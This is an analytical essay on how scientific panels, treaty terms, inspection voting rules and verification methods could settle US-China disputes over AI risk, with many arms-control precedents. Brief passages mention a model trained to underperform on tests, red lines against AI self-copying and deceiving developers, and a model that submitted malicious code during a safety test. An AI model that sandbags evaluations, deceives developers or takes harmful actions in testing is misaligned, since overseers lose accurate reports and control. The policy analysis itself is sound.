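| Body | Mandate | Who chooses members | Evidence | Dissent | Link to negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 Conference of Experts | Say whether a test ban could be policed | Governments | Existing data, with one underground test | One agreed report | Talks began ten weeks later |
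| Group of Scientific Experts | Design a monitoring network | Governments | Its own worldwide tests | Consensus | Reported to the forum that negotiated the treaty |
| OPCW advisory board | Advise on relevant science | Director-general, from governments' nominees | Mostly existing research | Collective reports | Advice reaches member states through the director-general |
| UN panel on AI | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Existing research | Must document disagreements | Informs a UN dialogue, with no treaty talks |
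| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarize evidence on general-purpose AI | Chair's team, with advisers from governments | Existing research | Describes the range of views | Informs AI summits |

Only the seismologists ran their own tests. The two AI bodies review others' findings, many of which come from the companies whose models are in dispute.

### Testing models together

National AI institutes have begun to produce shared data. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on an Anthropic model before its release. The same month, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of such institutes. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint exercise, in which several institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download.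 They compared results on general knowledge, multilingual questions and the model's tendency to invent facts.

These subjects are less alarming than weapons, but they suited a first attempt because no institute had to reveal secrets. Later exercises covered AI agents. China has never belonged to the network, though, and the joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came from the British and American governments. The report can reassure them that they measure the same thing, but China has little more reason to accept it than if one of them had written it alone.

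Unofficial contacts between Chinese and Western scientists go further. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from both sides, including Bengio and Tsinghua University's Zhang Yaqin. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their developers. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 covers several of the same dangers. The scientists may have influenced Chinese practice, or Chinese and Western developers may have noticed the same risks independently.

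*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work could make all AI more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They conclude that shared testing protocols and methods for verifying agreements are among the safest subjects for cooperation. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons are much riskier, because the questions may contain sensitive information. Some of these researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the unofficial dialogues, so they have an interest in finding cooperation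 possible. Their advice is still cautious, since it puts verification tools ahead of the tests that would reveal most about the threat.

### Can experts create agreement between governments?

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas developed a theory of why such contacts might matter. He called the experts an epistemic community, a network of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and a policy goal. When leaders face a new and uncertain problem, they ask experts for advice. If the experts in several countries belong to the same community, the leaders hear similar advice and their policies begin to converge. Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments that were hostile to one another cooperated from the 1970s. He found that countries where marine scientists had gained influence in government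 adopted the strongest measures.

The history of the test ban partly supports the theory. The seismologists came to share standards and a design, and their system became part of the treaty. But the Soviet position changed after Gorbachev took power, and it is hard to show that the group caused the change. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists' contacts influenced Gorbachev's decisions on testing, and that Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who helped arrange the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan, played an important role. On the evidence of the group alone, it is safer to claim only that its members had a tested design ready when their governments wanted one.

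Barth's account of the 1959 talks is the main objection to the theory. The scientists all knew the same seismology, but they split by nationality because the two delegations had no agreed rule for handling awkward data. Even Charles Richter's magnitude scale had become three scales that did not quite agree, and Fedorov complained that the argument was "boiling down to horse-trading".

The weight of an expert's statement therefore depends on which side it helps. Suppose a government wants a claim to be true, and its expert repeats the official line 80 percent of the time and otherwise gives an honest opinion, which is right 90 percent of the time. The expert will support the claim 98 percent of the time if it is true and 82 percent of the time if it is false. The ratio is only 1.2, so the endorsement is weak evidence. But a denial is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.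 Hans Bethe's support for the decoupling theory was persuasive for the same reason, since the theory hurt the case for the test ban he wanted.

A Chinese scientist who warns about a Chinese model, or an American who says a threshold is too strict on foreign companies, tells other governments more than either would by agreeing with their own government. A panel could make such statements easier by collecting members' estimates privately and publishing the spread without names. If the estimates still split by nationality, the panel would at least learn that more discussion was unlikely to help.

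Many of the same people in the AI safety community advise the UN, write the international report and attend the unofficial dialogues. Haas would expect their shared beliefs to make them influential, but an official who doubts those beliefs may see one faction speaking through several bodies. Panels would be more convincing if they included competent skeptics, such as researchers who doubt that current methods will lead to dangerous autonomy.

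### What a panel could settle about AI now

A panel with money for experiments could do much to resolve several disputes, including whether a given model helps beginners in the laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. If about 6.6 percent of people without AI succeed, as in that trial, a new trial would need roughly 630 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four countries could each recruit about 160 people and follow the same protocol. This would be expensive, and the models tested would be out of date by the end, but the governments would have a common method and a jointly produced estimate.

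Other questions would be easier for a panel to study. METR's estimate of one model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and a panel could choose the scoring rule before the next test. It could train small models with older and newer methods to narrow the range of estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a capability is falling. It could also measure how often a sensor at a data center mistakes an ordinary commercial service for a forbidden training run. This last task is closest to the seismologists' work, and it requires real hardware in several countries but not access to anyone's best model.

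Norwegian research on seismic signals offers an encouraging precedent. Skeptics had suggested that a country could hide a nuclear test by setting it off just after a large earthquake. A Norwegian recording from September 1979 captured a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka, followed a minute later by a Soviet explosion of less than one kiloton. The earthquake masked the explosion in the usual frequency band, but the explosion stood out clearly at higher frequencies. Ringdal and colleagues think that publishing the recording effectively disposed of this method of evasion. This was possible because the skeptics had described the method precisely enough for others to look for it, and the researchers had data they could publish.

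Many disputes about AI do not meet those conditions. The American benchmark for dangerous cyber capability is classified, and CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Details of biological tests could help an attacker. American claims about Chinese theft of AI technology may rest on intelligence that no panel will see. Companies also hold back their strongest models and the methods behind them.

Daley proposes a panel whose members have security clearances or the trust of both sides. It would use threat models that the governments had agreed on in advance, disclose its funding, and have others repeat its tests. It would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep its methods secret. For example, each government could give the panel a confidential set of questions, and the panel would run both sets on the same model and publish the scores. A large gap between the scores would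 show where the governments' ideas of danger differ.

The arrangement would still depend on what the developers handed over. A company that wanted to look harmless could submit a weaker version of its model, or one trained to underperform on the tests. The panel could check that a published model matched the one it had tested, but to check a model that the public never sees, it would need access to the company's computers and training records. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered that access to a rival's scientists.

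## Treaty terms for parties that disagree about the facts

A scientific panel takes years to produce results, and even a good one would leave some disputes open. Governments that want an agreement sooner can write terms that set out what to do while they still disagree. Chemical and nuclear treaties contain several kinds of these terms, and researchers have drafted versions for AI. The terms rarely end a dispute, but they can replace it with a question that is easier to answer.

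### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. The definition covers chemicals by default, so the treaty does not need a complete list of dangerous ones.

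The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and where inspectors routinely go. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may keep no more than one ton of them in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics. A poison on none of the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

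This meant that members did not have to agree about Novichok before condemning its use. The agent that poisoned the Skripals in 2018 was not on any schedule, but the attack still broke the convention because somebody had used a toxic chemical to harm people. Members later added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, following proposals from Russia as well as from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. This first change to the schedules took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

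The weakness of a purpose test is that governments can argue about the purpose. In October 2002 Russian security forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. Russia called this law enforcement. Critics replied that a dose that deadly could not fit a permitted purpose. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not rule against police use of such chemicals in aerosol form until December 2021, when they did so over Russia's objections.

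Negotiators could adapt the definition to AI by banning any system unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and its abilities, safeguards and number of users fit that purpose. If a military laboratory with no vaccine program trained a model on data about how viruses spread between people, inspectors could object to the mismatch without first agreeing on how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

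The definition would work much less well for general-purpose models. Chemists make sarin deliberately, but developers who train a model to write good software also get one that can find ways to break into software. Anthropic can truthfully say that it offers Mythos to people who defend networks, but a Chinese official could still doubt that defense is its only purpose, because the same abilities help attackers equally well. A definition based on purpose also misses loss of control, where nobody intends the harm. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a safety test run by the British institute, and any sensible treaty would permit such tests.

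The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress toward superintelligence, presumes intent instead of requiring proof of it. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test. Under the agreement, unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would only have to show that a developer had exceeded a limit. But the presumption would also apply to a company that had miscounted its operations, and a government would hesitate to report an honest mistake that the treaty treated as an attempt to build a forbidden system. Letting the accused rebut the presumption with its training records would help, but it would bring back some argument about intent.

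### A limit and someone to change it

The draft's main limits are on training compute, measured in total operations. A separate rule lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At its rated speed, a cluster of 16 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, which helps show how large each training limit is.

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
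|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight | Up to one week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | One week to two years |
| More than 10^24 | Ban | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10^23 | Ban | More than ten weeks |

Under these limits, nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they note that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the ban slightly below the compute used to train some of the better models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The gap leaves a margin for better methods.

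They also argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150 kt limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. But that limit led to years of argument over how to measure yield. Operations should be easier to count than yield was to measure, because the draft puts inspectors inside the building. The draft also counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total, so a developer can't lower the figure by calculating with less precise numbers.

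The more serious problem is that a fixed limit on compute loses its effect as training methods improve. The draft therefore lets the director-general of a technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

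Suppose a discovery cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of 7.2, the gain that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer. The director-general lowers the limit from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23. Chinese experts think the discovery cut the compute needed only by half, so Beijing vetoes the change. The old limit returns on the thirty-first day, even though both governments believe it is too high.

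Negotiators could avoid this by reversing the default, so that the limit fell threefold every year unless both governments agreed to hold it. A disagreement about the pace of progress would then leave the stricter figure in place. But a limit that began at 10^24 would fall in a little over four years to 10^22, an amount of computation that 16 chips can do in a week. To give the same protection, the exemption for 16 chips would have to shrink at the same rate, reaching a single chip within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues use this argument to justify restricting research as well as training, since otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

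A treaty could also let a majority decide. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, two-thirds of the members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Governments have used this procedure several times as the science improved. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, though they might accept majority votes on technical details such as how to count operations.

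The draft does reverse the default for new training methods. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may use only methods on an approved list, so a dispute over a new method leaves it forbidden. This is safer if the method turns out to be dangerous, but it also gives each government an easy way to obstruct its rival, because either country's inspectors can refuse any run in that range, including one for a harmless medical model. Fear of retaliation might restrain both, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either government could veto those too.

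### Who has to be convinced

When an alarm is ambiguous, the voting rule can matter more than the evidence. The two main test cases have opposite defaults. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51. China had wanted a two-thirds majority but agreed with the United States on 30 votes in the last weeks of negotiation.

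To compare the rules, imagine an AI treaty with a council of 51, on which neither the accuser nor the accused sits. A power sensor at a data center records a pattern that is ten times as likely if the operator is conducting a forbidden training run as if it is not. The members trust the accused country to different degrees:

| Council members | Chance of cheating before the alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one alarm, if it is only twice as likely under cheating |
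|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 suspicious members | 20% | 71% | 96% | 33% |
| 25 undecided members | 5% | 34% | 84% | 10% |
| 16 trusting members | 1% | 9% | 50% | 2% |

Suppose members of a 51-member council vote for an inspection if they think cheating is more likely than not, vote against it if they put the chance below 15 percent, and otherwise abstain. After one alarm, 10 vote in favor, 16 vote against and 25 abstain. The test-ban rule requires 30 votes in favor, so no inspection takes place. With the same votes, the chemical weapons rule lets inspectors go in, because it requires 39 votes to stop an inspection.

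A second independent alarm would persuade the undecided members, and the test-ban rule would then allow the inspection too. Waiting for that alarm may be tolerable after an underground explosion, which leaves radioactive traces for weeks. The delay is more dangerous with a training run, because a developer can finish the run and move the model elsewhere while the council waits.

The chemical rule has limits too. If all the members' engineers thought the pattern was only twice as likely when a country is cheating as when it isn't, the 41 undecided and trusting members would vote to stop the inspection. The rule lets governments act when they trust a country to different degrees, but they still need to agree that the alarm is meaningful evidence of cheating.

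Inspecting every site that sensors flag would send inspectors to many innocent sites. Suppose a treaty covers 100 data centers, one of which is violating it, and the sensors catch 80 percent of violations and flag 2 percent of innocent sites. On average, they would flag about two innocent sites and 0.8 guilty ones, so about 70 percent of inspections would be at innocent sites. Each visit could expose commercial secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, but at a data center the computers hold the evidence that inspectors need.

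Governments may also be reluctant to use a rule that favors them. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria. If an inspection found nothing, the government that requested it would be embarrassed and could expect a demand for an inspection in return.

Scher and colleagues modeled the challenge inspections in their draft AI agreement on those for chemical weapons, and require access within 24 hours of a decision. But the draft's voting rule is stricter than either treaty's. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are the only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the monitoring data and letting each run its own verification effort.

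In a treaty between two rivals, giving each side a quota of inspections would work better than voting on each one. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and neither had to convince anyone before using one. A suspicious government could act on weak evidence, but doing so would leave it fewer inspections for stronger leads. The AI draft already allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each government could order some of those itself, the veto would matter much less.

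### Consultation and warning

Governments can also agree to explain their actions to each other without agreeing on limits. *Under human control* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Consultation is therefore probably the most both would accept now.

The best-documented example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to discuss compliance with SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. In 1973 American satellites found new silos under construction at Soviet missile fields, which would have violated SALT I if they were missile launchers. The Soviets said the silos were protected launch control posts, and American intelligence later came to the same conclusion. The Soviets complained that shelters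 American crews had put over silos during construction work blocked the view of Soviet satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

In these cases one side knew the answer and had a reason to share it, but the Commission was less useful when the accused government was hiding a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two kinds of radar look much alike, so the Commission could not refute this. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, compared the Commission to an Orwellian memory hole for American complaints. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

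The Commission dealt with treaties that set limits, but warnings can work without limits. Since 1988, an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notices are meant to keep a radar operator from mistaking a test for an attack, and the agreement does not restrict the number of launches.

Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. The AI draft would require developers to hand over all their training code and data before starting, which is much more than most governments would accept today. A simpler notice could give only the place, the dates and the approximate amount of compute.

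Even notices from operators would make sensor readings more informative. Suppose honest operators give notice of 90 percent of the activity that would set off an alarm, and operators hiding a run give none. If an alarm is ten times as likely at a site hiding a run as at an honest one, an alarm without notice is 100 times as likely. A government that had put the chance of a hidden run at 1 percent would raise its estimate to 50 percent after an alarm without notice, compared with 9 percent if there were no notice system. If honest operators forgot to give notice half the time, the estimate would rise only to 17 percent. The system therefore depends on honest operators giving notice reliably.

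A notice does not show what a developer is training. A laboratory could accurately report a run's size and dates while training a model for cyberattacks. Companies would also tell competitors roughly when to expect their next product, although a government office could keep the details confidential.

A warning is useful only if it reaches the right people. Weeks before Norway launched a scientific rocket in January 1995, it notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first known time. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The officials running it will have to connect it to the people who watch for cyberattacks as well as to diplomats.

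The parties will also need deadlines, because a government that hasn't answered a question looks much like one with something to hide. Scher and colleagues would require a government to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They hope this would be quick enough to keep the other side from acting first. But a deadline can't force anyone to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

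### Evidence that protects secrets

A consultation would be more convincing if each side could prove its answer without revealing its models, code or data. Baker and colleagues divide that task in two. Inspectors must check that declared work on AI chips is what the operator claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

For declared work, the operator could record a digital fingerprint of each stage of a training run. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but cannot be used to reconstruct the data. A small cluster of computers that both sides had helped to secure would later rerun randomly chosen stages and compare the results with the recorded fingerprints. Inspectors would learn whether the fingerprints matched but would never see the model.

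Inspectors can check a large run with little compute by rerunning a random sample of its stages. If 2 percent of the stages were false, rerunning 149 randomly chosen stages would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false stage. If 10 percent were false, 29 would be enough. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false stage, and researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such checks.

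To find undeclared work in a known data center, inspectors could compare the total declared work with the site's total activity, estimated from measurements such as electricity use. The accuracy they need depends on how large a run the treaty allows. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, and the estimate could be off by 5 percent. The operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would take about 231 days to perform 10^26 operations but only a little over two days to perform 10^24. The same measurements could therefore support a treaty that limited only enormous runs but be nearly useless for the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

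Hidden sites present a similar problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but a site of that size running at full speed would exceed the computation limit in their draft in about 28 hours. They therefore want governments to move all clusters of more than 16 chips into declared facilities within 120 days, rather than rely on satellites. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit, so these methods are not yet designed for the smallest runs the draft would ban.

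| Verification method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | The inspecting side may not trust the manufacturer | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and testing |
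| Power and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total | Needs secure computers to rerun some of the work | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Possible soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People can lie | Possible soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Other countries cannot easily check it | Already in use |

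Since the technical methods are not ready, verification would at first depend heavily on people. Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret project had a half percent chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others, a project known to 500 people would face a 92 percent chance of exposure within a year, while one known to 20 people would face less than 10 percent. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to them and their families. Even so, few employees of a secret military laboratory would take the risk, and as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a project.

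Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build chip security that could resist a capable state, though less secure versions might be possible in months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that physical access, such as keeping inspectors permanently in data centers, can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Physical access is the most practical option in the near term, but it also reveals the most to inspectors. Governments that want less intrusive inspections later have to pay for the engineering before they have a treaty.

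These methods suit disputes over hidden information, where one side doubts that the other ran what it declared. They would not show whether a permitted model is dangerous. They also cannot verify a rule when no one could have recorded the evidence that would distinguish compliance from violation.

### Human control and the Kargu-2

The commitment on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting may be such a rule. According to AsiaOne, he gave at least three versions of it in one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

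These versions would ban different things. Warships of both countries carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly. If the commitment covers any military decision, these guns may already violate it. If it covers only major actions, it would not apply to a single drone that chose its own target. If it covers only the launch of an operation, a general could approve an attack and leave every later decision to software. Beijing has not published its own version, so nobody can say which one China accepted, or whether it accepted any.

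Even with clear treaty wording, evidence would remain a problem, as a dispute over Libya shows. In 2020, forces of the internationally recognized government drove back troops led by Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and other weapons had hunted down the retreating troops, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel described it as an autonomous weapon programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. News outlets around the world reported that a machine might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

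The report gave no evidence of which mode the drones were in and did not say that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous functions, but its chief executive said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel could be right about what the drone was able to do, and STM about how soldiers used it.

Physical evidence could not easily show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target, because a damaged truck looks the same in either case. An investigator who started at even odds would still be at 50 percent after examining a hundred trucks. The software would show whether the drone could attack on its own, but not whether it did. A recording of radio traffic might help, since a live video link would suggest that an operator was watching. The absence of a link would prove less, because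 the operator could have chosen the target before losing contact.

Suppose investigators had perfect records showing that a soldier launched a Kargu-2 drone toward a road full of enemy vehicles and the drone then selected which to hit. Governments could still disagree about whether a human was in control. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so the Kargu-2 would qualify. In 2018, China proposed a much narrower definition to a UN meeting, covering only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. The Kargu-2 would probably not meet that definition.

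The most promising evidence would be a log that officers could not alter, showing what they saw and when they approved each attack. Such a log would reveal attacks that no human approved. It would provide less clear evidence about an officer who spent 30 seconds on each of 120 targets. The two governments could set a minimum review time, but soldiers in battle would have good reasons to ignore it. Each side would also have to show its rival records of real operations, and neither has offered to do so.

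Negotiators might do better to start with the few decisions that matter most. The 2024 commitment by Xi and Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it took a year of diplomacy to reach, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Outsiders cannot verify it, but both governments have strong reasons of their own to keep software out of that decision, so each risks little by trusting the other. The temptation to cheat is much greater with drones, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

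For conventional weapons, the governments could begin by clarifying their terms. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text there could define "major military operation" and state whether a human must approve each target or only the start of an attack. That would give later negotiators something to verify.
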